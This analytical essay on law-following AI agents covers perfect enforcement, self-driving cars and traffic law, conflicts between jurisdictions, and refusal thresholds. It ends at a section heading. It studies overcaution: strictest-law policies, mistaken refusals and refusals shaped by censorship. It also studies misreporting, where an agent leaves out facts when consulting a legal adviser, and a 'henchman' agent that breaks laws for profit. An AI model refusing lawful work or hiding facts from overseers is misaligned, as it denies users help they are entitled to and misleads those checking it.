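Even if officials and owners can now easily detect every breach, it isn't obvious that they should act on every one. In *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008), Christina Mulligan asked when technology should enforce the law completely and when it should stop short. She discusses digital locks that prevent people from copying films or songs. Because a lock can't distinguish lawful copying from unlawful, it also stops a teacher who wants thirty seconds for a lesson. Automatic copyright filters have the same fault. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that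 an audience member at the 2013 conference on robots and law complained that YouTube's system removed legitimate videos, and that the law professor Harry Surden concluded that appealing should be as easy as taking a video down.

The legal scholar Bart Custers makes a different argument in *The Right to Break the Law?* (2023). He thinks that perfect enforcement by technology leaves no room for civil disobedience, which makes legal rules harder to challenge and so slows the development of the law. In 1998, for example, Houston police arrested two men under a Texas law against gay sex that officers hardly ever enforced. The men's appeal led the Supreme Court to strike down such laws in 2003. If a device had prevented the breach, there would have been no arrest and no appeal, whereas strict punishment might have produced a test case sooner. Custers's argument is therefore stronger against technology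 that makes a breach impossible than against technology that catches everyone who commits one.

In their 2026 workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues compare automated compliance with perfect enforcement and note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Their example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which authorities have enforced selectively. If software monitored the whole internet for compliance, rules that have rarely mattered would start to constrain people, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement.

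Something like this happened in Germany on a small scale. In January 2022, a Munich court awarded a man €100 because a website had loaded its typeface from Google's servers, which disclosed his internet address to Google. Within months, German website owners were getting letters demanding about €170 each for the same fault. Berlin prosecutors suspected one lawyer and his client of using software to find the sites and passing off its visits as those of an offended person, and searched their premises that December. The Munich ruling did little harm as a decision about one website, but it became a nuisance when somebody could apply it to thousands of small businesses at almost no cost.

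### Compliance is not quite enforcement

The standard arguments against perfect enforcement concern what the state does to people, and most of them do not apply to an agent that declines to help break a law. An agent that keeps to the speed limit doesn't watch or fine anybody, and its principal can still take the wheel. A protester who wants to be arrested for blocking a road can still sit in it, even if an agent won't help.

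They apply better as people come to depend on agents. A shop owner who has used an agent for all her paperwork for five years may no longer know how to do it herself, so a refusal may stop her completely. The refusal also comes before the act, so she has no officer to plead with and no court to appeal to. At the 2013 conference, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog considered perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. Since millions of people may use agents built on the same few models, one strict interpretation of a minor rule could bind all of them at once, whereas a thousand police officers would have interpreted it in different ways.

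O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons for not always demanding perfect obedience from an agent: it can be hard to predict how a law applies to the facts, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. The first reason does not apply when the rule is as clear as a speed limit. The second is weaker for agents than for people, because disobedience tends to change the law when somebody openly defends it, and an agent that double-parks for its user's convenience is not arguing for reform.

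The article ends by urging that the law should expect agents to obey "at least as rigorously as it expects humans to". This standard is easy to apply to murder but ambiguous for a speed limit, because the statute may set the limit at 65 miles an hour while police tolerate 72. The workshop report adds that an agent's designers must choose whether to interpret a rule by its wording or by its purpose. An agent that goes by purpose might sometimes treat driving safely at 68 as complying with what the legislature wanted. But it would then be deciding for itself which rules to take literally, and it could do the same with a rule that its principal merely found inconvenient.

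### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much room for choice a plain rule leaves. They gave 52 programmers speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, recorded during an hour-long commute, and a table of the speed limits along the route. They asked each programmer to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the work.

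The students worked alone but received different instructions. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes students who were given the same car and the same speed limits but arrived at anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. On the strictest approach, an ordinary driver could collect more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where there were never more than two police cars. The students had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, whether its length made it worse, and whether to allow for small excesses. Even with cruise control set exactly at the limit, the car still went over it on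 hills.

The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she said yes only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

The result is a warning to anyone who automates punishment, and Hartzog drew the wider lesson that there is "law on the books and law on the street". The result bears less directly on an agent's own conduct, because much of the possible variation comes from how offences are counted, and an agent deciding how fast to drive never has to count them. It only has to know whether it is over the limit, and a speedometer and a table of limits leave little room for dispute about that. The agent does share the students' problem of tolerance. If the legislature hasn't decided whether 66 is acceptable and whether a hill is an excuse, a programmer will have to decide.

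The students' lack of legal training may not fully explain the spread. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, Escher and colleagues recruited experts in both computer science and law to build tools that advise laypeople on whether a statute applies to them. Preliminary results still showed considerable variation in how the experts understood and encoded the statute, so even experts evidently have to choose between interpretations. In the 2013 experiment, the people who wrote the specification made those choices, and the researchers concluded that someone with real rule-making authority should make them.

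### Strict and lenient self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have had to make these choices on public roads, among drivers who routinely break the rules. In Great Britain in 2023, the Department for Transport's roadside counters recorded about 45% of cars exceeding the speed limit on motorways in free-flowing traffic, and a similar share on 30-mile-an-hour roads. In surveys by the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, roughly half of drivers admit to driving 15 miles an hour over the limit on a freeway in the past month.

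Google's early self-driving cars had trouble in traffic when they drove more strictly than the people around them. In a 2009 test, one got stuck at a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other cars to stop completely and their drivers kept creeping forward, the *New York Times* reported in 2015. In November 2015, a policeman in Mountain View, California, pulled over a Google prototype that was holding up traffic at 24 miles an hour in a 35 zone, but he didn't issue a ticket. Dmitri Dolgov, who led the software work, had already told Reuters in 2014 that Google's cars could exceed the speed limit by up to ten miles an hour, because keeping to it among much faster traffic could be dangerous.

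A law that most people break can still be worth obeying. Speeding plays a part in roughly a third of fatal crashes in the United States, where traffic killed about 39,000 people in 2020. The robotaxi company Waymo says its cars follow posted speed limits. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25.3 million miles of the cars' driving with claims against human drivers and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The cars also never drink or look at a phone, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from obeying the law. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a car that obeys the law is bound to be dangerous among drivers who don't.

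Tesla let drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software choose a setting that rolled the car through some intersections with stop signs on every approach, at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The car did this only on roads with low speed limits, when it detected no people or other cars nearby. Many human drivers do the same. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, objected that Tesla's feature was illegal and increased the risk of a crash. In early 2022 Tesla recalled the software in nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature, although it knew of no crashes or injuries the feature had caused.

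A person who rolls through a stop sign commits a minor violation that leaves no record. To make its cars do the same, Tesla's engineers had to write down the behavior, including a top speed, and ship it to thousands of customers. The regulator could then read the company's policy of breaking a traffic law and order the company to change it. Officials may not accept a product feature that breaks a law in a way they tolerate from people, which gives developers of other agents a reason to make them strict even where nobody would blame their users.

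Waymo is strict about speed but has been less strict about parking. Its fleet of about 300 cars in San Francisco collected 589 parking tickets in 2024, worth $65,065, the *Washington Post* reported. That is about two tickets per car, at about $110 each. Waymo said a car will sometimes stop briefly in a loading zone when it would otherwise have to block a busy road or drop the passenger far from the destination. Delivery drivers make the same choice every day. On some streets, a robotaxi that never stopped illegally could not drop anyone off. The fines are modest, and Waymo pays them.

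In 2025 Waymo also began to make its cars drive more like the people around them. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars got stuck and disrupted traffic. Assertive driving can be legal, as when a driver promptly takes her turn at a junction. But a company that trains its cars to hesitate less has to make sure they still hesitate where it matters.

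That autumn, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about twenty times since the start of term. Drivers must wait while these buses display a stop sign and flashing lights for children getting on and off. Waymo recalled its software in December, and the district said that violations had continued after an earlier fix. Waymo had not decided to allow this, so the episode is evidence of a software fault more than of deliberate leniency. It still shows the danger of giving a car one level of strictness for all traffic law, since a robotaxi that treated the rule on school buses as loosely as the rule on loading zones would eventually kill a child.

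Until recently, police in California had no good way to respond when a driverless car committed a moving violation, because a ticket for something like an illegal turn needs a driver, whereas a parking ticket goes to the car's registered owner. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a drunk-driving checkpoint and remarked that their citation books had no box for a robot. Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let officers issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

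The notice carries no fine, but the department controls the permits that companies need to operate, so a company that receives many notices may have more to lose than a motorist who receives a few fines. Officers can still choose not to issue a notice. The manufacturer can't rely on that, because its whole fleet makes the same turn in the same way, and one strict officer is enough to start a file.

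## When laws differ from place to place

A robotaxi that makes an illegal U-turn in San Bruno breaks only California's law. It is harder to tell which place's law applies to an agent that works online. Suppose a furniture dealer in Atlanta asks an agent to phone a supplier in Los Angeles, haggle over a price and record the call. The agent's developer is in Seattle, and its servers are in Virginia. Georgia and Virginia would allow the agent to record the call without telling the supplier, but California and Washington State would forbid it because they require everyone's consent.

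Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, user or deploying business is located, or where the people it affects are. They also ask who should choose among these, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. None is an obvious choice. A legislature can decide how far its own law reaches, but it can't stop another legislature from applying its own law to the same conduct. Courts choose carefully, but usually after the agent has acted. A developer has reason to prefer the law of whichever place can fine it, and a user may prefer the law of whichever place allows what they want to do.

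Designers could avoid choosing between laws by having the agent obey the strictest one that might apply. They could instead have it obey the law where the user is, which is simple and close to what most people expect of themselves. Or they could have it work out case by case which place's law governs, using the conflict-of-laws rules that courts apply when a dispute has links to several places.

### Recording a phone call

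American federal law lets a party to a call record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states are stricter. In California, secretly recording a confidential call can bring up to a year in jail, and the other party can sue for $5,000 per violation.

Under the strictest-law policy, the dealer's agent would start by telling the supplier that it is recording. This takes one sentence, and most suppliers will stay on the line. But suppose a tenant in Atlanta wants to record a landlord, also in Atlanta, who threatens her over the phone. He won't repeat the threats if he knows he is being recorded. Georgia law allows her to record him secretly, so an agent that insists on announcing the recording because its developer is in Seattle deprives her of evidence she has a right to collect.

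An agent that obeyed the user's local law would help the tenant, but it would also record the supplier without telling him. Salomon Smith Barney's brokers in Atlanta did much the same when they recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, as Georgia law allowed. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied California law after comparing how much each state's policy would be harmed if its law were ignored. Ignoring California's law would leave Californians unprotected whenever an out-of-state firm called them. Applying it would do Georgia little harm, because Georgia allows secret recording but doesn't require it, and the firm could comply with both laws by announcing the recording. However, the court refused to award damages for past calls because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

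An agent that reasoned as the court did would correctly announce the recording to the supplier and record the landlord secretly. But it would need to know where the supplier is, and a Los Angeles number may belong to someone who moved to Atlanta years ago. It would also have to guess which state's courts would hear a claim, because states have different methods of choosing which state's law applies. *Kearney* was a civil case, whereas in a criminal case a state court applies only its own state's law, so two states could both prosecute over the same call.

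Even announcing that a call is being recorded may not be enough if the announcement leaves out the AI's developer. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let callers go ahead with a lawsuit over AI software that Google supplied to the customer-service lines of companies such as Verizon. The callers alleged that Google could use their conversations for its own purposes, and the judge thought this could make Google an eavesdropper. Similarly, a supplier who agrees to let a dealer record a call may not have agreed to let the developer of the dealer's AI listen.

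### Serving a cannabis shop

A cannabis shop in Denver faces conflicting laws even if it does business only within the city. Colorado licenses the shop and taxes its sales, but federal law makes its whole business a crime. The owner might ask an agent to reorder stock, pay the staff and update the menu on her website.

The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that 24 states and the District of Columbia have removed some of their criminal prohibitions on recreational marijuana use by adults. But federal law still makes all unauthorised activity involving marijuana a crime everywhere in the country, and anyone who knowingly helps with a federal crime commits one too. An agent under the strictest-law policy would therefore refuse to order the stock, and would probably refuse to run the payroll or write the menu. It could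 still prepare the owner's federal tax return, because the government taxes illegal businesses as well.

Telling the agent to obey the user's local law doesn't resolve the conflict for a user in Denver, where both federal and Colorado law apply. If the designers told the agent to consider only state law, they would need to explain why a state's permission should override a federal ban on selling cannabis but not a federal ban on racial discrimination. Conflict-of-laws rules don't help either, because they are mostly for choosing between authorities of equal rank, and the Constitution gives federal law precedence over conflicting state law.

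So an agent that honestly applied any of the three policies would turn the shop away. Having the agent refuse to help only with serious crimes, which would solve most of the problem with speed limits, doesn't work here, because selling cannabis is a federal felony and large quantities carry mandatory prison terms. The shop stays open because recent administrations haven't prioritized prosecuting businesses like it. Medical marijuana has firmer protection, because since fiscal year 2015 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. But the Congressional Research Service points out that even this only limits enforcement and leaves the criminal liability in place. A designer who wants an agent to serve the Denver shop must let the agent treat long-standing official tolerance as permission.

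The federal rules for medical marijuana businesses also changed in 2026. Controlled drugs fall into five schedules, and Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with no accepted medical use. On 23 April, the Justice Department moved marijuana covered by a state medical licence from Schedule I to Schedule III. Businesses that grow or sell it can now comply with federal drug-control law if they register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), although they may still violate a separate federal law on unapproved medicines. In May, an agent still relying on the law as it stood in March would have refused all work for these businesses, when it should have asked each client about registration.

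By November, an agent also needed to ask about the client's suppliers. Suppose a medical dispensary applied for registration in May and wants to buy from a grower that never applied. On 30 October, the DEA issued guidance that forbade applicants from buying from growers that hadn't applied, and gave them until 29 November to fix their supply chains. On 25 November, a federal appeals court paused that part of the guidance while it considered a challenge. An agent that last checked the law on 24 November would refuse to place the order on 30 November, but one that checked on 26 November might place it. The second agent should still hesitate, because the pause doesn't establish that the grower has federal authority to sell. The National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026) warns of this.

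Federal marijuana law may change further. In early November, the DEA and its opponents filed their final briefs on whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III, and the judge had yet to decide, according to Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*. Even under Schedule III, the Denver shop's recreational sales would remain a federal crime.

### How the strictest law adds up

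Obeying the strictest law makes a difference of one sentence for the furniture dealer, but it denies the shop owner nearly all the help she wanted. The policy's total burden on users also depends on how many places' laws the agent has to consider.

Suppose an agent refuses any task that is illegal in at least one of 20 jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction independently forbids 3% of tasks. A task is lawful in all 20 with probability 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so the agent refuses about 46% of its tasks. With five jurisdictions, it would refuse about 14%.

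These numbers are illustrative, and real laws overlap a great deal. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, so if an agent already refuses to help with a fraud under one country's law, applying the other nineteen countries' laws adds no refusal. If all 20 jurisdictions forbade exactly the same tasks, the agent would refuse only 3%. If half of each jurisdiction's 3% were common to all of them and the other half independent, it would refuse about 27%, and the increase would come entirely from laws that only some jurisdictions have.

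Most errands involve only a few jurisdictions. Ordering a fence involves one or two, and the dealer's phone call involves four. But something published on the open web can reach people in every country, and some governments claim that their laws apply to people abroad. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers offences such as subversion even when they are committed outside the territory by someone who isn't a permanent resident. An agent that obeyed every law claimed to apply would have to impose Hong Kong's limits on a student writing a blog in Toronto.

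Sometimes there is no strictest law to obey, because obeying one country's law means breaking another's. A French statute of 1968 makes it a crime to hand over business documents as evidence for a foreign court, except through treaty channels. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts may order companies to produce such documents anyway. If a company under such an order asks an agent to gather the files, the agent either helps it break French law or, by refusing, leaves it in breach of the order.

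### Laws against dissent

In July 2022, a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a local councillor, to seven years in prison for criticising the invasion of Ukraine at a council meeting. That March, Russia had made it a crime to spread what it considered false information about its army. An agent that obeys the user's local law would have to refuse to help another Muscovite write a similar speech.

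Some models already refuse political requests in a pattern that resembles national censorship. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Chinese and American ones. One experiment changed only the setting of a request, using China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Another experiment varied whether a request would help people act together and which political side it supported. Refusal depended more on collective action than on political side, and the models tended to refuse even requests to mobilise people peacefully in support of the government.

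This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who tolerate much criticism but suppress whatever might lead to street protests. But the models also refused some plain criticism that was unlikely to do so. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a government learns from complaints and so has some reason to allow them, whereas a developer gains little by allowing them and may get into trouble. If they are right, a vague legal duty on developers produces more refusals than the government would want. Counting refusals would also miss part of the effect, because in Chinese the models more often deflected a question instead of declining it.

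The experiments don't prove that regulation caused the pattern, since Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and in their developers' other choices. Comparisons of overall refusal rates also depended on which models the researchers included, so the experiments that changed only the setting are better evidence.

These restrictions may also affect users in other countries. A filter on a developer's own servers affects only people who use that service, but a restriction trained into a model is still there when someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found the difference between Chinese and other settings even in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A user in Nairobi who runs such a model may encounter refusals shaped by Chinese politics, even though nobody decided that Chinese law should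 apply to her.

Supporters of law-following AI don't want agents to enforce such laws. Kolt and colleagues think a robustly aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less sure about a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. They also warn that agents that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and eventually the rule of law. However, one of the main arguments for using law was that developers would not have to impose their own ethics, and much of that advantage disappears if an agent needs ethics to decide which laws count. Hernandez Delgado (2025) similarly argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the proposal underestimates conflicts between legal systems and that following the spirit of the law "collapses back into value alignment".

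Perhaps an agent could use one law as grounds for disregarding another. Kolt and colleagues suggest aligning agents with international human rights, which would at least be a legal standard. The main treaty protecting free speech, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, doesn't bind China, which signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. It does bind Russia, but it allows restrictions necessary for national security or public order, and a Russian court upheld Gorinov's conviction on appeal. To help the Muscovite, the agent would have to trust its own reading of the treaty over that of the local courts.

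Designers could instead ask who made the law. The argument that law is more legitimate than a company's ethics relies on elected legislatures and independent courts, so it doesn't apply to the censorship rules of a government that voters can't remove. An agent could ignore China's rules on this ground without judging what people should be free to say. This is probably the best available test, but somebody still has to decide which governments pass it, and elected governments restrict speech too. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and Thailand, which holds elections, imprisons people for insulting the king. An agent that judged laws only by their origin would obey the German law, which many people would accept, and perhaps the Thai one, which far fewer would.

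Under conflict-of-laws rules, a court can refuse to apply a foreign law that offends its own country's basic public policy. In 1975 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a Nazi decree that had stripped Jewish emigrants of their citizenship and property. Lord Cross wrote that English courts should refuse to recognise such a decree as law at all. Similarly, a 2010 US statute stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

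An agent that reasoned like these courts would have legal grounds to ignore repressive laws, but it would be applying one country's public policy. A court in Moscow makes no such exception for Russian law. If a developer tells its agent to reason like a court in California, the agent will apply American views on free speech to everyone, including Germans whose elected representatives chose differently.

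An instruction to "follow the law" can't exclude repressive laws without some value judgement. But designers can make that judgement once and publish it, for instance as a list of the legal systems and kinds of law the agent will disregard, so the agent doesn't have to make it with every request. This would still require much less judgement than value alignment does, because the agent would defer to local lawmakers on theft, tax, planning and most other subjects.

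### Finding out where people are

An agent can't apply local law without knowing where people are. Kolt and colleagues mention live location data, information about the user or the deploying business, and contracts that specify a jurisdiction. All of these can mislead. A company may route its employees' internet traffic through its head office, so that a clerk in Madrid appears to be in Chicago. People can also disguise their location deliberately with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country. Proton, which sells a VPN, reported that its hourly sign-ups in Britain rose by more than 1,400% when the country began requiring age checks on pornography sites in July 2025. Proton's own figure doesn't show how many people avoided the checks, but it suggests that many will disguise their location to avoid a rule they dislike.

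If an agent doesn't know where its user is, it can assume the strictest law applies, but then it will refuse whatever that law forbids, even for users in places where it is legal. Assuming the most lenient law rewards users for hiding their location. The agent can also ask. Honest users will usually answer, and needless refusals hurt them most.

Even an agent that knows the place needs to know the current law there. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal databases that developers update regularly and agents can consult before acting. The updates would need to be frequent. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service expected a stricter federal definition of hemp to take effect in November. By 30 October, Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reported that hemp would become illegal on 11 December unless Congress acted, and a congressman was still looking for a larger bill to attach his own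 to. An agent that relied on the April information might have turned away a seller of hemp drinks several weeks too early.

Dishonest users can also try to bring an agent under a permissive country's law, by registering a company there to deploy it or by accepting terms of service that choose that country's law. Courts don't let people escape criminal law by contract, and European Union rules generally preserve the protections of a consumer's home country regardless of the contract. An agent that relied on the contract alone to decide which law applies would be much easier to deceive than a court.

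If the agent follows the law where the affected people are, a fraudster who targets pensioners in Leeds gains nothing by registering his company abroad, and moving his victims would be harder. The same rule would also have protected the Californians whom the Atlanta brokers recorded. It works badly for publishing, though, because a blogger in Toronto would have to obey the speech laws of every country where she has readers.

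## How sure an agent should be before it refuses

Even an agent that knows which country's law applies will often be unsure whether a particular act breaks it. If it refused whenever it had any doubt, it would do almost nothing, and if it refused only when it was certain, it would help with a lot of lawbreaking. Designers therefore need a refusal threshold, the estimated probability of illegality above which the agent declines to act.

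### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an act is unlawful, V its value if it is lawful, and L the loss it causes if it is unlawful. If refusing has a value of zero, acting is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, which is positive when p is below V/(V + L).

If V is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10%. If L is 999, it is 0.1%. The right threshold therefore depends on the task. An agent that used 0.1% for restaurant bookings would refuse legitimate requests, while using 10% for orders of dangerous chemicals would eventually lead it to supply a poisoner.

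Very low thresholds are hard to use because the agent has to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.5%, which few lawyers would claim to be able to do. An agent that reports 1% whenever it means "almost certainly fine" will refuse every task with a 0.1% threshold, including the harmless ones.

L is also hard to quantify, and should include harm to other people as well as any penalty the user pays. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe (2022) wanted legal risks to weigh heavily in an agent's decisions, and thought this might work particularly well if whoever deployed the agent had to buy insurance. The premium would give a rough price for the risk. Some participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI were sceptical. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues note that insurance does not seem to have made companies improve their cybersecurity, and that insurers may not be able to gather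 the data they need on AI.

### Asking before acting

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to hire two tables for the pavement outside on Saturday. There is a 20% chance that her street requires a permit, which she doesn't have. She gains $100 if the tables are lawful, but the fine and the obstruction to passers-by cost $900 if they aren't. Hiring the tables has an expected value of 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $900, or −$100, and refusing has a value of $0, so the agent should refuse.

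But the agent could ask the council first, which would take time and trouble worth $10. If the answer is reliable, the agent hires the tables only when they are lawful, so asking is worth 0.8 × $100 − $10, or $70.

Asking is better than acting when the loss it avoids, pL, is greater than its cost, k. It is better than refusing when the value it preserves, (1 − p)V, is greater than k. With the café's figures, the agent should go ahead without asking if p is below about 1%, ask if p is between 1% and 90%, and refuse without asking only above 90%. The 10% threshold therefore matters little to an agent that can ask cheaply. The range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks as questions become more expensive, and disappears when a question costs $90.

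The answer also has to be good. If the council's clerk is right 90% of the time, whether or not the street needs a permit, asking is worth $44. If the clerk is right less than about 73% of the time, the agent does better to refuse. Asking the user herself can be less reliable still, since she wants the tables. (How products can ask without exhausting their users is a separate problem of design.)

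### How small errors add up

An agent may misjudge only a small share of lawful tasks and of unlawful ones, and still be wrong most of the times it refuses. Suppose it receives 10,000 tasks, of which 1% are unlawful, and it refuses 95% of the unlawful tasks and 5% of the lawful ones. It then refuses 95 unlawful tasks and 495 lawful ones, so 84% of its 590 refusals are mistaken. Lawful tasks are so much more common that even 5% of them outnumber all the unlawful ones.

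The check may still be worth having. It prevents 95 unlawful acts but also blocks 495 lawful ones, so it does more good than harm if L is more than about 5.2 times V. The threshold formula gives the same result, because a task that fails the check has a 16% chance of being unlawful, and V/(V + L) is below 16% when L is more than about 5.2 times V. A developer who sees that most refusals are mistakes should also consider how bad the 95 unlawful tasks would have been before concluding that the agent is too strict.

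Even so, refusing outright is wasteful if someone can answer the agent's question. If each task had the same dollar values as the café's, asking about all 590 would cost $5,900 and save lawful work worth $49,500.

Wrongful refusals also add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent organising a conference takes 100 lawful steps, such as emailing speakers and copying their photographs, and has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it stops at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To interrupt only 5% of such tasks, it would have to reduce its error rate to about one step in 2,000.

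Assuming the errors are independent is probably too pessimistic. An agent that flags the copyright in one speaker's photograph will flag the next nineteen for the same reason, and one answer can settle them all. If the errors always occurred together, the check would interrupt only 1% of tasks. The true rate for most tasks must lie between 1% and 63%.

Judging each step separately can also make an agent too lenient. An agent that accepts a 0.1% risk of illegality on each of 100 steps has nearly a 10% chance of doing something unlawful by the end, if the risks are independent. A designer who cares about the total risk has to set a limit for the whole task.

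An agent's errors may affect some users more than others. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a model that has learned in training, without being told, that men commit more violent crime than women. Suppose it estimates a 12% chance that a man who wants his former wife's address means her harm, and an 8% chance for a woman who wants her former husband's. With a threshold of 10%, it refuses him and helps her, although they made the same request. The workshop report warns that a refusal meant to avoid illegality could itself break discrimination law in this way, especially where the law forbids practices with unequal effects, whatever their purpose.

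### O'Keefe's procedure

The most explicit procedure for a law-following agent in doubt comes from the outline program in *Law-Following AI 1*. An agent considering an act for its principal would follow these rules:

1. If the act is clearly illegal, don't do it.
2. If it may be illegal, give the Counselor, a legal adviser, all the relevant information in an unbiased way. Get the Counselor's opinion on the expected legal consequences, weigh them against the benefit to the principal, and decide.
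3. Otherwise, do it.

O'Keefe doesn't specify how likely it must be that an action is illegal before it counts as "may be illegal" or "clearly illegal". In the café's case, the calculation of when to ask suggests thresholds of about 1% and 90%, respectively. The weighing in the second rule repeats the threshold calculation with a better estimate of p.

O'Keefe expects that an at least partly automated Counselor will eventually be more robust and efficient than a human lawyer. The Counselor might even be part of the agent itself. Its opinion concerns an idealised legal dispute in which everyone knows the facts and neither side has better lawyers, so it should not consider whether the café owner could outspend a complaining neighbour.

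This depends on the agent's honesty. An agent rewarded in training for getting favourable opinions may learn to leave out relevant facts. For example, it could ask whether a client may look up a woman's address, but not mention that she moved to get away from him. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably disclose what they know and intend. He also lists the related problem of teaching the agent to recognise its doubts without rewarding it for ignorance. If consulting the Counselor is slow and often ends in a refusal, an agent trained to finish tasks may learn not to notice that a task is legally doubtful.

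### Putting a price on lawbreaking

An agent that weighs legal consequences against benefits seems to treat breaking the law as acceptable whenever the benefit is large enough. If the café's tables were worth $8,100 on Saturday instead of $100, the threshold for refusing would rise from 10% to 90%, and the agent would put them out even if they were very probably illegal. It would also take greater legal risks for rich clients with valuable projects than for poor ones.

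In the 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues criticise this attitude. They borrow the "bad man" from an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a person interested only in what the law will do to him. On one reading, the bad man breaks the law whenever he expects to gain more than he loses, and their AI henchman does the same. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to behave instead like someone who takes what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, and treats legal rules as guides to conduct that create real obligations.

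Unlike the henchman's procedure, the 2022 procedure rules out clearly illegal acts before any weighing, however profitable they are. It also ignores the chance of escaping detection, because the Counselor imagines a dispute in which all the facts are known. A henchman that expected only 1% of illegal tables to be noticed would count the $900 loss as $9, which would raise its threshold to about 92%.

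These differences answer much of the objection but not all of it. An act with an 85% chance of being illegal might not count as clearly illegal, and a large enough benefit would still justify it. Designers could cap the threshold so that an agent never goes ahead when the chance of illegality is above, say, 30%, whatever its principal stands to gain. For serious crimes, they could leave the principal's gain out of the calculation. A cap would sometimes stop a valuable act that was lawful, but it would prevent principals from getting exceptions because they have more to gain.

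An agent can't avoid weighing legal risk to some extent, since even sending an invoice carries a tiny risk of illegality. The objection is much stronger against an agent that knowingly breaks the law for gain than against one that is honestly unsure whether an act is legal and has to decide how careful to be.

### Predicting what a court would decide

The formula requires an estimate of p, which an agent could get by reading the law and interpreting it independently. In the 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might sometimes lead the agent to radically unorthodox conclusions, and that an agent ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably decide. The agent would then defer to an institution that people already accept as the authority on what the law means, and it could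 do so even when the law is unsettled.

An agent using this method has to choose which court's decision to predict. In the dispute over Perplexity's shopping assistant, an agent that correctly predicted the trial judge's decision would have stayed out of Amazon customers' accounts, but it would have used them to shop if it had correctly predicted the appeals court's decision instead.

Some legal questions are unlikely to reach any court. American judges usually dismiss lawsuits claiming that a president sent troops into combat without the approval Congress requires, so an agent at the Defense Department would have few rulings to predict from. O'Keefe and colleagues think this may be the method's most important practical limit, because many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to be tested in court. This is awkward for them because government is where they most want agents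 to follow the law.

A prediction must also leave out improper ways of winning. An agent might correctly expect its principal to win by bribing the judge, frightening the jury, lying under oath or destroying evidence, or expect a presidential pardon, but none of this makes the conduct lawful. The 2025 article compares the problem to one federal judges face when they must apply state law on a point the state's own courts haven't settled. They make an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule. A federal judge who guessed that the state court would favour the defendant because its swing justice takes bribes would clearly be doing it wrong.

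If millions of agents follow predictions of the same courts, one judge's ruling could change how all of them behave. The article calls this dangerous even if every judge acts in good faith, because it would magnify one person's mistakes and eccentric opinions. It suggests sending disputes about the law governing these agents first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country.

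A bare prediction is not much use to someone who wants to contest a refusal. If the agent tells the café owner only that her tables have a 31% chance of being illegal, she can't point out that it has confused her street with the one behind it. The workshop report stresses that legal systems also depend on explanations. It describes a way to diagram a legal argument so that a reader can check each step against its source.

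### Why the people who bear the risk are cautious

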